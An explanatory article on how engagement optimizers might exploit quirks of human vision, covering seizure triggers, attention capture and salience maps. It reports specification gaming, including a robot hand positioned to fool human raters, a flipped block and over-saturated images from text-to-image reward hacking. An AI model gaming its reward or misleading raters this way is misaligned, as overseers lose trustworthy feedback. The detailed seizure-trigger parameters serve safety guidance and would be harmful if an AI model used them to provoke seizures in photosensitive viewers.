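# AI optimizers and perceptual exploits in human attention

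## What a perceptual exploit is, and how an optimizer could find one

Software now chooses many of the images people see, and it makes a growing share of them. Social media feeds, video platforms and advertising systems show items to viewers, record what the viewers do, and show more of whatever did well. This process can end up using quirks of human vision. For example, a sudden flash at the edge of a screen draws attention even from someone trying to ignore it, and a flat picture can suggest depth. A *perceptual exploit* is a stimulus that raises the software's score by acting on such a quirk rather than by offering what the viewer values. A thumbnail would be an exploit if it won clicks because its border flickered, but not if it won them by showing a goal that a football fan hoped to see.

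An *optimizer* is any process that tries stimuli, scores them, and keeps or makes more of those that score well. A news site that tests two photographs against each other for an hour and keeps the one with more clicks is a simple optimizer. An optimizer's *reward* is the number its builders set it to raise, such as average minutes watched per visit. *Engagement* is recorded viewer behaviour used as a score, such as clicks, watch time, likes and purchases. An optimizer runs in a *closed loop* when the responses to each round of stimuli determine the next round, as when a generator draws ten new variants of yesterday's most-clicked picture.

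Engagement metrics record what people do, including things they later regret. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of chips. The host infers that the guest wants more and refills the bowl. The guest finishes that too, and goes home wishing there had been fewer chips. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that platforms infer wishes from behaviour in the same way, so they could misread their users even if their incentives were perfectly good. Engagement metrics also favour emotionally arousing or morally charged content, which people were more likely to click and share in studies that *Beyond Likes* (2025) reviews.

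Many designs hold attention without exploiting a quirk of vision. *A Necessary Evil* (2026), a study of how teenagers make sense of privacy and safety settings, describes how autoplay, notifications and endless feeds work by always having the next item ready. It also cites a review of 43 papers in which Monge Roffarello and colleagues identified eleven damaging patterns of attention capture. An endless feed would hold a viewer whose perception had no flaws, so it is not a perceptual exploit. "Superstimulus" is a broader term that often appears in the same arguments. *Cautions about LLMs in Human Cognitive Loops* uses it for stimuli much more intense than those in the environment where humans evolved, such as a candy bar, which is denser in sugar and fat than anything in nature. The candy bar still provides sugar, whereas a perceptual exploit need not provide anything. In practice the distinction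 is blurry. A thumbnail with an enormous startled face draws attention because people look at faces, but it may also accurately indicate that somebody in the video gets a fright.

### Search without understanding

An optimizer can find a perceptual exploit without knowing anything about vision, much as dog breeders selected for traits for centuries without knowing genetics. In an invented example, a platform has two thumbnails for the same video, identical except that one has a thin flickering border. 5.0 per cent of viewers click on the plain one and 5.3 per cent click on the flickering one. A rule that uses only click rates and shows the better performer more often will settle on the flickering one. If the system then generates variants of it, some will flicker more strongly, and the rule will keep those as long as clicks continue to rise.

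Researchers have observed the same process in image generators, with a scoring model in place of a human viewer. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the scoring model gave higher scores to pictures with people in them, and the generator began occasionally adding human figures that the prompts had not asked for. In one *Pref-GRPO* (2025) run, the score kept climbing even as the pictures became severely over-saturated at around training step 160. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar failure across diverse reward models, which still gave high scores to artifact-prone images. Combining several reward models only partly helped. The generators developed these habits because training adjusted them towards higher scores, without anyone specifying that people or strong colours would raise the score.

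The weakness in these cases was in the scoring model, though, and human observers could see that the over-saturated pictures were bad. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes a more suggestive result, in which an image was computed against a model that predicts brain responses. The image raises the predicted activity of a face-sensitive region about four times as much as a photograph of a face does, but this figure is also a model's output, not a measurement in people.

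### The robot hand of 2017

An early documented case does involve human eyes. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train simulated robots on tasks for which nobody could easily write down a reward, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the method. A rater watches two clips of the robot's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one; contractors took three to five seconds over an average pair. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each moment of a clip a number, and the totals for two clips, R(A) and R(B), fix the predicted chance that the rater prefers clip A:

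$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

If two clips have equal total predicted reward, the model predicts that the rater is equally likely to prefer either. If clip A's total is higher by 1, the predicted chance that the rater prefers it is about 73 per cent. Training the robot's controller to raise the predicted reward changes the robot's behaviour, and the rater then compares clips of the new behaviour, so the rater is part of a closed loop.

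OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its manipulator between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp on screen. The raters saw a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene, so they could not tell whether the manipulator was around the object or in front of it. They approved, the reward model learned to predict their approval, and nothing in the training pushed the controller towards the harder skill of grasping. The researchers addressed this by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which made depth easy to judge.

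More ratings might not have helped. Christiano and colleagues found that a steady supply of new ratings keeps the controller from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. When they collected ratings only at the start of training, a Pong-playing agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys. But new ratings cannot correct a mistake that the raters keep making. The white lines worked because they changed what the raters saw. The case shows that a search scored by people can find an image that misleads human depth perception. It is not evidence about attention, because watching the clips was the raters' task.

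Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the hand as one example of behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In another example, a robot was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. A very good algorithm may also find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, leaving the poorer one closer to what the designer meant. This implies that a reward for images can be harmless while the system picks from a hundred human-made thumbnails and become harmful once the system can draw any thumbnail.

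### When an exploit does harm

Let X be the set of stimuli that a system can show, R(x) the reward that stimulus x earns, and C(x) the harm it does to the viewer. The optimizer looks for the x in X with the highest R(x). It will push towards a harmful exploit when X contains the stimulus and R reflects the stimulus's effect but not its harm.

If any of these conditions is removed, the optimizer is no longer pushed toward the exploit, although it could still cause harm by accident. A service that only ranks still photographs cannot select for a flickering border, because X contains none. If the reward is a survey answer from a month later, a border that gained a few extra clicks would hardly affect it. And if the builders subtract the cost, making the objective R(x) − λC(x), a large enough weight λ makes the exploit a losing choice. That last remedy is the obvious one, but it requires somebody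 to measure C, and a click log doesn't record tiredness or whether the viewer would rather have spent the evening elsewhere.

C can also stand for different things, and we can infer little about the others from evidence about one. Attention capture, a shift of attention caused by the stimulus rather than the viewer's goal, is real and usually small. In *The dual impact of irrelevant visual onsets*, Dissegna, Betteto and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people to judge the tilt of a small striped patch in the middle of a screen. On a fifth of the trials, a white disk appeared off to one side for a tenth of a second, just before the patch. The disk slowed responses by an average of 35 milliseconds in the first block of trials.

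A stimulus can also bias a judgement without shifting attention. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) described an experiment in which people chose which of two images looked more like a cat, though neither showed one. Both images carried an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make a vision model misclassify an image. One perturbation pushed the models towards "cat" and the other towards a different answer. When the perturbations were small, people's choices shifted by 2 to 3 per cent in the direction that fooled the models.

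Photosensitive epilepsy, in which flashing light or certain patterns can trigger seizures, is the known case where an image alone can cause bodily harm. The conditions above suggest a hypothetical way an optimizer could miss this harm. A viewer who has a seizure stops watching, which lowers the reward, but a slight increase in clicks from everyone else would outweigh the loss of one viewer in many thousands.

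Watch time, the score platforms most visibly care about, doesn't measure any of the three, since people may watch for an hour because the film is good.

### The case for worry, and the reply

In *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) writes that Twitter keeps him scrolling for hours with little to show for it, though it uses only primitive machine learning to choose among existing posts. Future systems will be able to generate text, sound and video tailored to one person, using the record of that person's past behaviour online. Adversarial perturbations show that an outsider can steer an artificial neural network with great precision, for example by slightly altering an image of a bear so that the network classifies it as a truck. The cat experiment hints that the human brain is somewhat vulnerable too. Sohl-Dickstein concludes that people should worry more about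 "manipulative superstimuli".

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a related point about search, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame* quotes at length. He calls a platform that waits for people to make videos and then ranks them "a very, very poor optimizer". A neural network produces a generated video, so engineers can adjust it directly to increase engagement, or even the dilation of the viewer's pupils. The quotation doesn't mention that engineers can't calculate gradients through a human viewer. The direct method therefore needs a model that predicts the viewer's response, and it inherits that model's errors. It may end up producing the equivalent of over-saturated pictures, which score highly on the model but don't appeal to people.

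Sohl-Dickstein's argument is weak where it moves from a shift of 2 to 3 per cent in a forced choice between two images, neither of a cat, to control over what someone buys or believes. Sohl-Dickstein offers the experiment as a motivating example, which seems appropriate. Some of the thought experiments in the written version also go well beyond quirks of vision. In one, every website shows a face that gives you in particular butterflies in the stomach and tells you to drink Coca-Cola; in another, an advertiser controls the approval of artificial peers. These would work through attraction and the wish to belong. Sohl-Dickstein proposes correspondingly broad defences: laws against stimuli that produce "anomalous effects on human behavior", tools to detect them, and a filter that would rewrite a message to keep its information and remove the manipulation.

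The main reply is that people can look away, adapt and leave. Readers made similar points under *GTFO of the social internet before you can't*, a post on the forum LessWrong that tells the story of a man who gives more and more of his life to a video feed. One said they could see from the beginning how it would end and simply turned away. Another accepted that the pull was real but objected that the story ended in chronic misery rather than captivity, and compared online life to a city whose residents learn to avoid its dangers. The post's author answered that chronic misery is still worth preventing, and meant the title literally.

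Laboratory work gives the reply some support. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), a group that included Sohl-Dickstein, tested altered images on people and found that the images misled them mostly after brief exposure, which suggests that a second look often helps. People also learn to ignore distractions. In three replications of an older experiment, Savelson, Hauck and colleagues (2025), in *Learned distractor rejection*, had people search for a green circle while a shape in another colour competed for their attention, and the distraction faded after two or three encounters. The delay caused by the white disk also shrank, from 35 milliseconds to 9 over four blocks of trials. When Dissegna and colleagues showed the disk on half or more of the trials, it stopped capturing attention and even began to speed up responses, because people could use it to predict when the patch was coming.

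It is less clear how far this protects people outside the laboratory. Disks that appeared on only a fifth of trials were still capturing attention in the last block. *Distinct underlying mechanisms contribute to learning-dependent distractor rejection* cites evidence that people who learn to avoid a specific distracting feature no longer avoid it in a second session on another day. Habituation to sudden onsets may last longer. Dissegna and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who had stopped reacting to the disk on the first day were, if anything, slightly faster when it appeared on the next two days. An optimizer that kept varying its stimuli and used each one sparingly might keep capturing attention, though these experiments did not test that. The participants also had a task that gave them a reason to ignore the distractor, and someone scrolling to pass the time has no such reason.

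Leaving is the viewer's strongest defense because it can lower the optimizer's reward. If a platform scores itself on watch time over months, a stimulus that drives people off the platform lowers the score, and the search moves away from it. The search has no such reason to avoid a stimulus whose harm viewers never notice or never connect with the feed. Looking away or leaving helps least with photosensitive epilepsy, because a person has to see the flashes before turning away.

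## How flashes, red light and stripes trigger seizures

About one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy. Most other people get discomfort or a headache at worst from watching a flashing screen, and researchers only partly understand why. *Visually sensitive seizures* (Fisher, Acharya and colleagues, 2022), an evidence review for the Epilepsy Foundation, an American patient organisation, concluded that the mechanisms remain largely unknown. However, several steps between the screen and the seizure are fairly clear.

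### From the screen to the seizure

Signals from the eyes reach the visual cortex, at the back of the brain. A sudden flash over a large part of the screen makes many neurons there fire at nearly the same moment, and a regular series of flashes makes them do so repeatedly. According to Fisher and colleagues, an abnormal reaction requires a response that is both large and synchronized. Stripes that drift steadily in one direction cause discomfort and a large blood-flow response in the brain, but they don't provoke seizures, presumably because the neurons they excite don't fire in step.

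In most people, the visual cortex limits its response to strong input through gain control, much as a camera shortens its exposure in bright light. Fisher and colleagues raise the possibility that a failure of gain control could explain the large responses in photosensitive people. There is better evidence that their visual cortex is over-excitable in some way. Visual stimuli evoke larger electrical responses in them than in healthy people, and a weak magnetic pulse to the head is more likely to make them see spots of light. In computer models of the visual cortex with impaired inhibition between neurons, strong stimulation leads to "winner takes all" behaviour.

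Abnormal activity begins once the synchronized excitation covers more than a critical area of cortex, whose size differs from person to person. The activity can then spread, and studies that combined brain scans with electrical recordings traced it from the visual cortex through the parietal lobe to the frontal lobe. The thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, was involved only when a generalized tonic-clonic seizure followed. In this kind of seizure, a person loses consciousness and their body stiffens and jerks.

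*The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof-of-principle trials* (Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and Löscher, 2025) describes evidence from a naturally photosensitive subspecies of baboon. When surgeons removed the baboons' occipital lobes, which contain the visual cortex, the abnormal discharges stopped. This suggests that seizures that seem to involve the whole brain at once may start locally and spread quickly. It also fits reports from many patients, who notice odd sensations or see images before they lose awareness.

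*Photosensitive Epilepsy and Image Safety* (Harding and Harding, 2007) reports that, among patients with seizures caused by visual images, 79 per cent have tonic-clonic seizures, 10 per cent have absences (brief lapses of awareness), 6 per cent have sudden muscle jerks and 5 per cent have focal seizures, which begin in one part of the brain. The milder kinds are probably more common than this, because some people see a doctor only after a convulsion. In one study of 36 patients, only about half noticed the jerks that a flashing lamp had just caused.

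### Measuring photosensitivity

Clinicians test for photosensitivity by flashing a lamp at a patient while electrodes on the scalp record an electroencephalogram (EEG), a trace of the brain's electrical activity. They look for a *photoparoxysmal response*, a burst of abnormal activity that the flashes evoke. An older scale divides this response into four grades, from spikes confined to the visual area to activity that spreads across the whole brain. Specialists now consider the mildest grade normal.

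*Methodology of photic stimulation revisited*, by Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité, Rubboli and colleagues, sets out the European procedure. A lamp flashes for five seconds at a time, at increasing rates. As soon as the EEG shows a generalized response, the technician stops the lamp and notes the rate as the lower threshold. The technician then starts again at 60 flashes per second and works downwards to find the upper threshold. A patient might respond to rates from 8 to 40 flashes per second. The width of this range is related to the patient's risk of seizures in daily life, and it changes with age and medication. Clinicians need to test many rates because a single rate misses some patients. In a group of 70 photosensitive patients, testing only 18 flashes per second would have missed about 15 per cent.

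A photoparoxysmal response doesn't always come with a visible seizure, and some people who have one never have a seizure in daily life. Even so, the response may not be harmless. Researchers measured children's simple reaction times during responses with no outward signs, found that every child was slower, and argued that these episodes were seizures.

The test can also miss people who are at risk. Of 35 people who had had a seizure while playing a video game, only 52 per cent showed a photoparoxysmal response. Fisher and colleagues point out that the real world contains far more possible triggers than laboratories test. A normal EEG shows only that a patient tolerated a particular lamp, so it doesn't rule out a seizure from new images that a system might generate.

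### Flash rate, contrast and area

The best data are on flash rate. Harding and Harding report the share of photosensitive patients at risk at several rates, and *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024) adds figures for 1.5 and 5 flashes per second.

| Flashes per second | Share of photosensitive patients who respond |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2% |
| 3 | 3% |
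| 5 | 11% |
| 50 | 49% |
| 60 | 15% |

Sensitivity peaks between the slow and fast rates in the table, at 16 to 20 flashes per second according to Harding and Harding and 15 to 20 according to Fisher and colleagues. Harding and Harding know of no patient who responded above 65 flashes per second. The peak has changed little in newer work. Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and Löscher put the most common range of sensitivity at 10 to 30. *Visually-provoked seizures* (Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), the Epilepsy Foundation's latest consensus, advises media designers to avoid bright flashing patterns between 10 and 20 flashes per second.

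These shares come from tests with a lamp much brighter than a screen, so fewer patients would respond to the same flash rate on a television. Clinical lamps range from 400 to 10,000 candelas per square metre or more, whereas most video guidelines assume a screen that reaches 200.

The figures for 50 and 60 flashes per second help to explain why seizures triggered by television varied by region. Cathode-ray televisions flickered about 50 times a second in Europe and about 60 times a second in North America and Japan, whatever the programme showed. More than 60 per cent of European patients had their first seizure while watching television. Modern flat screens have removed most of that flicker, so the risk now depends mainly on what the video contains.

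Contrast matters because a larger change in light drives a larger response. One measure of it is modulation depth, the difference between the brightest and darkest levels of luminance, L, as a share of the brightest:

$$m = \frac{L_{max} - L_{min}}{L_{max}}$$

A screen that alternates between 200 and 100 candelas per square metre has a modulation depth of 0.5. Fisher and colleagues report that Parra and colleagues greatly reduced photoparoxysmal responses to video by lowering its modulation depth, which barely changed what the pictures showed.

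A larger lit area is more likely to trigger a seizure because it excites more of the visual cortex, so the excited region is more likely to exceed the critical area. Flashes in the centre of vision are also more likely to trigger one than flashes at the edge. Police lights rarely provoke seizures, perhaps because they seldom fill much of the view.

Harding and Harding report that 67 per cent of patients showed no sensitivity when only one eye saw the flashes, so doctors advise patients to cover one eye. Shutting both eyes generally doesn't help, because bright light passes through the eyelids and spreads across the retina. Jordan and Vanderheiden note that even a quick viewer needs at least 160 milliseconds to start looking away. A video at 60 frames per second shows nine frames in that time.

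### Red light and stripes

The evidence on colour is mixed. In some studies that Harding and Harding cite, coloured and white flashes of equal luminance had similar effects. Other researchers found that deep red light was more provocative, even when dim. The usual explanation is that the retina's three types of cone, the cells that detect colour, partly inhibit one another's signals. Most light excites more than one type, but deep red light excites only the cones that respond to long wavelengths, so the other types don't inhibit their signal.

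Red and bright light may act through separate mechanisms. When the researcher Takahashi gave patients filters designed to counter only one of the two, the filters suppressed the abnormal response in about half of the cases. Filters designed to counter both suppressed it in 90 per cent.

A pattern can provoke a seizure without flashing. In 1953 doctors described a boy who had seizures when he gazed at striped curtains or his father's tie. *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* summarises what makes stripes risky: high contrast, high brightness, even width and spacing, and a large pattern. The risk is proportional to the area of visual cortex that the stripes stimulate. It is higher if the stripes move back and forth or if the light and dark stripes repeatedly swap places, because this adds a rhythm that can synchronize the neurons.

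Researchers know much less about how these properties combine. Jordan and Vanderheiden explain that most experiments varied one property and set the others to highly stimulating values. We therefore have reasonable estimates of the risk from a small but otherwise very provocative flash, for example, but know less about a sequence that is moderately bright, moderately fast and moderately red. An optimizer that changed all of these properties together could produce combinations that nobody has tested.

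### Who is at risk

The estimate of one in 4,000 comes from English studies in the 1990s. A British survey from that decade found 1.1 new cases a year per 100,000 people of all ages, but 5.7 per 100,000 among those aged 7 to 19. In a large series of EEG recordings from children without acquired brain injury, photoparoxysmal responses were also more common at older ages, appearing in 1 per cent of those under five, 3.5 per cent of those aged five to ten and 4.6 per cent of those aged ten to fifteen. Among recordings from epilepsy patients over 15, the share was 1.2 per cent. Girls and women are about twice as likely as boys and men to have photosensitive epilepsy.

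The abnormal response is much more common than the illness. In a study of 743 healthy children without epilepsy, 8.3 per cent had the response. Inheritance plays a large part. If one identical twin is photosensitive, the other nearly always is too. About half of the people whose EEG shows photosensitivity don't know they have it.

Experts disagree about how many people grow out of photosensitivity. Harding and Harding say only a quarter of patients lose it in their twenties and thirties. Fisher and colleagues find the study behind this figure hard to interpret because it included many family members of patients and counted mild occipital spikes that specialists no longer regard as abnormal. In an older study, 10 of 18 unmedicated patients were no longer photosensitive at an average age of about 24.

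At a rate of one in 4,000, a video with 100 million viewers would reach about 25,000 people with the condition if they were as likely to watch as everyone else. Many of them would be children and teenagers.

### The Pokémon broadcast of 1997

On 16 December 1997, Japanese television showed an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in which a "vaccine bomb" exploded to destroy a computer virus. The series aired on 37 stations and had the highest ratings in its time slot in the Tokyo area, according to SME's news report from the time, *Japan Kids' Cartoon Triggers Seizures*. The animators depicted the explosion by rapidly alternating red and blue frames for about four seconds. The two colours filled large areas of the screen but differed relatively little in brightness, and later guidelines treated red flashes as a separate hazard.

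That evening 685 people, most of them children, went to hospital. Harding and Harding report that 560 of them had had definite seizures, and that 76 per cent of those 560 had never had one before. These 425 or so people could not have protected themselves by avoiding flashing images, because they had no reason to think they should.

The television set may also have mattered. Researchers later visited the homes of 13 photosensitive children. The televisions of those who had a seizure during the episode gave off more deep red light than the others.

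The wider count is much less certain. News programmes replayed the clip later that evening, and more people sought medical help. An official report found that over 10 per cent of all viewers had symptoms, including headache and dizziness. In *Pokémon Contagion*, Radford and Bartholomew put the number of children with some sign of illness at more than 12,000 and argue that photosensitive epilepsy explains only a tiny fraction of them. They attribute most of the rest to mass psychogenic illness, in which anxiety produces real symptoms that spread through a group. In a later Live Science article, *Cartoon Seizures*, Radford adds that accounts of thousands of affected pupils first appeared after heavy press coverage, when the children had been able to talk about it at school.

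Radford and Bartholomew's argument is persuasive for the thousands of other cases, but it doesn't explain the 560 definite seizures. It may also underestimate how many people reacted to the cartoon itself without having a seizure. Strong flicker can cause headaches, dizziness and nausea, so some of the 12,000 may have been in this group, but symptoms reported after the news had spread can't show how many. The numbers have also become confused in medical writing, where *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy*, a study of Chinese children, describes all 685 as having had seizures.

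The animators wanted an exciting explosion, and nothing suggests that they meant to hurt anyone. The case is relevant to blind search because it shows that people looking for a vivid effect can produce a harmful stimulus with ordinary tools, and may learn of the harm only after the broadcast. It isn't an example of an optimizer finding such a stimulus, since no algorithm chose the sequence and nobody had tuned it against ratings.

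Similar accidents happened before and since. In 1993 a British advertisement for Pot Noodle, an instant snack, caused seizures in three people. In 2007 a promotional film for the London Olympics showed a diver entering a pool and the water turning into multicoloured flashes. Thirty people reported seizures, although *Stroboscopic light stimulation safety within and beyond laboratory settings* notes that nobody medically verified these reports. By then Britain had rules against such sequences and software that could detect them. Flashing objects can trigger seizures too. *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children* (Gasparini, Dainelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two girls, aged 9 and 10, who had prolonged absence seizures set off by a popular pen with a flashing red light.

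The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, says in its *Guidance for the reduction of photosensitive epileptic seizures caused by television* (2023) that potentially harmful images are rare in natural-looking scenes, with exceptions such as photographers' flashes and disco strobes. A system that only ranks holiday videos would therefore seldom encounter such images. A system that can add effects, make rapid cuts and strengthen colours could move towards several risk factors at once if brighter and faster versions drew more clicks. Nobody has shown a system moving towards seizure triggers in this way.

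### Discomfort in people without epilepsy

Many of the images that provoke seizures are unpleasant for everyone. *Neuropsychological and Neurophysiological Mechanisms behind Flickering Light Stimulus Processing* cites experiments in which high-contrast light flashing about 15 times a second caused people strong discomfort. Photosensitive patients are most sensitive to flashes at close to that rate. Stripes can cause discomfort too, and the striped patterns most likely to trigger seizures can also bring on migraine.

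Fisher and colleagues propose an explanation based on the statistics of natural scenes. A picture contains detail at many scales, from broad areas of light and shade to fine texture. The visual system evolved to process the mixture typical of nature efficiently, with relatively few neurons active at a time. Even stripes have nearly all their contrast at one scale, and regular flicker has nearly all of its contrast at one rate. If vision is especially sensitive to that scale or rate, the image produces an unusually large response. On this account, an image becomes more uncomfortable as it departs from the natural mixture toward the scales and rates the eye detects best. Such patterns are rare in nature but common in modern cities.

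The same idea applies to colour, where researchers have a simple measure. On a standard chart of colours, designed so that equal distances look about equally different, each colour has two coordinates, u′ and v′. The separation between two colours is the distance between their points:

$$d = \sqrt{(u'_1 - u'_2)^2 + (v'_1 - v'_2)^2}$$

Large separations between neighbouring colours are rare in nature. Jordan and Vanderheiden describe experiments in which people without photosensitive epilepsy found striped patterns more uncomfortable as the separation between the stripes' colours increased. Haigh, Cooper and Wilkins then reanalysed an earlier study of photosensitive patients by Parra and colleagues, which had found that flashes involving red were the most hazardous. The separation between the alternating colours accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in how often patients had an abnormal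 response. Red may therefore be dangerous partly because it lies far from other colours on the chart. The fit is strong, but it comes from a single set of results, and Jordan and Vanderheiden call for more research before anyone bases a safety limit on it.

Discomfort is an unreliable warning of seizure risk, so turning away from what hurts is not a dependable protection. Drifting stripes are uncomfortable but don't cause seizures, and some people at risk feel little discomfort. In the study of 36 patients, 69 per cent reported discomfort in the eyes, compared with 25 per cent of a control group, so almost a third of the patients did not.

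A few patients are drawn to the trigger. In sunflower syndrome, a rare condition that mostly affects girls, patients turn towards a bright light and wave a hand in front of their eyes. In a recent study that combined video with EEG, 89 per cent of hand-waving episodes began less than a second after the abnormal brain activity, so the waving may be part of the seizure and not, as doctors long assumed, a way of inducing it. Researchers still don't know why the light attracts these patients, but several patients have told doctors that the experience is pleasurable. A viewer drawn to a screen in this way would count as engaged if engagement were measured by watch time.

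## What draws attention without the viewer's choice

A lamp that switches on at the edge of view briefly draws almost anyone's attention. Vision researchers have studied such involuntary shifts for over forty years. They can predict fairly well which part of a picture stands out, but they still disagree about when a person can resist attending to it.

### Computing a salience map

Salience is how strongly part of an image stands out from its surroundings. *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) describes a widely used way to compute it. The program takes a still picture and predicts the order in which a viewer will attend to its parts. It uses no information about what the objects are or what the viewer wants.

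The program splits the picture into three channels: intensity, colour and orientation. Intensity is the average of the red, green and blue values at each point. The colour channel contrasts red with green and blue with yellow, and the orientation channel picks out edges at four angles. The program also makes a series of smaller, blurrier copies of the picture. A point in a sharp copy serves as a centre, and the same point in a blurry copy gives the average of its wider surroundings. The difference between the two is the local contrast. For intensity, I, at a fine scale c and a coarser scale s, it is:

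$$\mathcal{I}(c,s) = |I(c) \ominus I(s)|$$

The symbol ⊖ means that the program enlarges the coarse copy to match the fine one, then subtracts point by point. If a spot has an intensity of 0.9 and its surroundings average 0.3, the map's value there is 0.6. Many neurons in the retina and visual cortex work similarly, because light at the centre of their receptive field excites them and light around it inhibits them. Six pairs of scales give 6 maps for intensity, 12 for colour and 24 for orientation.

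If the program simply added these 42 maps together, clutter in most of them could hide a strong peak in one. It therefore rescales each map to run from 0 to a fixed maximum, M, and finds the average height, m̄, of all the local peaks except the highest. It then multiplies the whole map by (M − m̄)². A map with one outstanding peak gets a large weight, and a map with many similar peaks gets a weight near zero. The program combines the weighted maps within each channel, applies the same normalization, N, to the three results, and averages them to get the salience, S:

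$$S = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[N(\text{intensity}) + N(\text{colour}) + N(\text{orientation})\right]$$

Suppose a picture shows ten upright bars, nine green and one red, all about equally bright. For simplicity, each channel has a single map, the weights are applied once and M is 10. In the colour map, the red bar reaches 10 and the green bars reach only 2, so the map's weight is (10 − 2)² = 64. In each of the other two maps, one green bar happens to reach 10 and the remaining bars reach 9, so each weight is (10 − 9)² = 1.

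| | Colour | Intensity | Orientation | Average without weights | Average with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 64 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Red bar | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9.3 | 219 |
| Strongest green bar | 2 | 10 | 10 | 7.3 | 49 |

Without the weights, the red bar leads by about a quarter. With them, its salience is more than four times as high.

The last stage is a winner-take-all competition. Simulated neurons, one for each location, accumulate input until the one at the most salient location fires first, and the focus of attention moves there. The program then suppresses that location for roughly 500 to 900 milliseconds so that the next most salient one can win. In one street scene, the focus moved first to an orange telephone box.

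Because the weights depend on the other peaks, a stimulus loses salience when its neighbours look like it. If four of the green bars turned red, the weight of the colour map would fall from 64 to about 20, and if all of them did, the weight would fall to zero. The 1998 program handles only still images, but later versions add channels for motion and flicker. In those versions, one flickering thumbnail would stand out strongly on a still page but would have no advantage on a page full of identical ones.

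The program reproduces some well-known results from human visual search. It selects a bar with a unique colour or angle first, however many other bars there are. When only a combination of features distinguishes the target, such as a red horizontal bar among red vertical and green horizontal ones, its search time rises with the number of bars, as people's does. The evidence from photographs was weaker because Itti and colleagues had no objective standard for where attention should go. They reported that most of the selected locations were objects such as faces, flags and vehicles.

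Designers can also run the calculation in reverse, by choosing where people should look and altering the picture until the salience map matches. Mateescu and Bajić (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Human Vision*, review several such methods. In one, a user ranks the parts of a photograph by importance, and software adjusts their brightness, colour and sharpness until their salience matches the ranking. In another, rotating a cable in a photograph led viewers to look more at the corner where it was. Mateescu and Bajić note that salience is easy to change but hard to change while keeping the picture attractive. An optimizer scored on clicks would need to keep the picture attractive only to the extent that ugliness reduced clicks.

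### Onsets, motion and rewarded colours

In 1984 Steven Yantis and John Jonides had people search for a letter among several others. Most of the letters were formed by removing lines from figure-eight shapes already on the screen, but one appeared suddenly in an empty space. In a difficult search, each extra object typically adds 10 to 50 milliseconds to the response time, according to Woodman's review *Visual attention* (2026). But when the target was the letter that appeared suddenly, the number of other letters made little difference, which suggests that people checked the new letter first.

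In two studies, such effects amounted to a small fraction of a second. van Diepen, Born and colleagues (2010), in *Visual Flicker in the Gamma-Band Range Does Not Draw Attention*, asked seven people to report which of three striped patches had changed. At the moment of the change, a white bar appeared above one of the patches for 50 milliseconds. People responded 62 milliseconds faster when the bar was above the patch that changed than when it was above another. The white disk that Dissegna and colleagues used caused a delay of 35 milliseconds.

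Movement also captures attention. Steven Franconeri and Daniel Simons reported in 2003 that people gave priority to objects that moved sideways or loomed (grew as if approaching), but not to objects that shrank. They suggested that attention favours events that may need an urgent response. In the same year, Richard Abrams and Shawn Christ argued that the start of movement matters more than movement itself, because objects that were already moving did not get this priority.

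A plain stimulus can gain the same power through learning. *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture* describes a design that Brian Anderson and colleagues developed. In the first phase, people search for a red or green circle among circles of other colours and earn a reward for each correct answer. One colour usually brings a high reward and the other a low one. In the second phase, the rewards stop and people search for the one shape that differs from the rest, whatever its colour. They take longer to find it if one of the other shapes has the colour that used to bring high rewards.

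Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011), in *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture*, found that reward also adds to the effect of a stimulus that already stands out. A salient distractor slowed people more if its colour had earned them a large reward than if it had earned a small one. The difference faded over several hundred trials without rewards. In *Reward predictions bias attentional selection* (2013), the same researchers found that previously rewarded colours captured attention most when people had just received a high reward and expected another. A feed that keeps supplying rewards might therefore maintain such associations, although these experiments used simple shapes.

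*Reward can modulate attentional capture, independent of top-down set* sets out another possible explanation. People select the rewarded colour hundreds of times in the first phase, so they may have learned a habit of selecting it instead of learning its value. *Distractors associated with reward break through the focus of attention* describes a task that Le Pelley and colleagues designed to separate the two. The colour of a distractor showed how much a correct answer would earn, but people never had to look for that colour. The high-reward colour still slowed them more, which suggests that the association with reward is enough to draw attention.

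### The dispute over whether capture is automatic

In 1993 the Dutch psychologist Jan Theeuwes proposed that attention shifts first to the most salient item in view, whatever the viewer intends. *Top-Down Prioritization of Salient Items May Produce the So-Called Stimulus-Driven Capture* describes the task that provided his main evidence. People look for a green circle among green squares and report the tilt of a line inside it. On half of the trials one square is red, and people respond more slowly on those trials even though the red square is never the target.

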